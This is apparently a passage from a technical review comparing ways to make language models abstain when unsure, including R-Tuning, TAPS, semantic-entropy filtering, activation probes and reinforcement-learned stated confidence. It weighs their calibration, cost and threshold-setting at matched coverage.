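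The matched-coverage comparison can't detect this failure because it chooses a new threshold for every test. In practice, a developer would have to set the threshold using graded answers from the finished model, and the questions should come from outside the training set. TAPS makes eight passes over its training questions, so the model probably gets more of them right than it would of new ones, and a threshold based on them would be too lenient. Terven and colleagues used 500 separate questions for this step, few enough that a developer could repeat it after every update. If the old probe still ranks answers well, it may need only a new threshold.

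### What this means for cleaner labels

At R-Tuning's coverage, filtering the starting model's answers by semantic entropy, with no abstention training, gave a risk 5.4 points lower than R-Tuning's. Beating R-Tuning is therefore weak evidence that a method for cleaning labels is worth using. CRaFT, GRAIT and GeoDe all use R-Tuning or the similar Cor-RAIT as a baseline, and the TAPS experiments include none of the three. CRaFT and GRAIT also gained mostly by giving fewer answers, which a developer can do with any estimator by raising its threshold.

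However, R-Tuning's poor result could have causes other than stale labels. These tests use its main form, which keeps every reference answer and so also trains the model on facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found that such training can by itself damage other answers. TAPS beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points but beat TruthRL, which stores no labels, by only 0.9. This pattern would fit stored labels being harmful, but R-Tuning also uses a different training algorithm from the other two.

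A convincing test of cleaner labels would train the same model once on the old labels and once on the cleaned ones, then compare the two versions at equal coverage. The cleaned labels would also have to produce better refusals than a confidence estimator fitted to the same model's answers.

### The case for training refusals into the model

A model trained only for accuracy answers every question, as Llama did in *KARL*'s tests, so it needs the estimator to abstain. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them without the estimator gets a model that answers everything. Trained refusals avoid this problem because they are part of the weights.

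Estimating confidence with semantic entropy requires generating ten extra replies to every question, although *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to match its performance with 41% fewer replies on average. A probe needs almost no extra computation, but it does need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

Refitting doesn't guarantee a good estimator either. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about supplied documents, some of which lacked the necessary information. After ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy, a probe fitted to the new model had an AUROC of only 0.55, and 0.53 on other datasets. They also trained a model to state its confidence as a number, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. That model had an AUROC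 of 0.69, and 0.68 on other datasets, and its accuracy on the original task was almost the same. A second full model trained to judge the answers reached 0.66 on the original task but only about 0.6 on other datasets. The add-on that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA also did worse on new material. On Natural Questions, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and refusing every question would have scored higher.

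Stated confidence keeps the threshold adjustable and needs no outside component, but reinforcement learning doesn't always make it match accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Fine-tuning the model to state the confidence found in its activations worked much better, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 3.1 points on familiar kinds of question. Because this fine-tuning happens after the confidence is measured, a developer would still have to check that the stated confidence fits the final checkpoint.

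Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, accept that a confidence threshold is natural when a model has already found an answer and can check it well. They argue that in other cases, confidence depends on the problem, how much computation the model may use, and how it checks its work. They therefore train a family of policies for answering or refusing, each suited to a different penalty for mistakes.

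A developer can also combine the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers of a Qwen3-8B model trained with TruthRL and used it to withhold more of them. On TriviaQA, the combination performed about as well as TAPS. On Natural Questions and PopQA, it was sometimes better at low coverage, while TAPS was better near TruthRL's own coverage. The probe can only remove answers, so it can't undo over-refusal.
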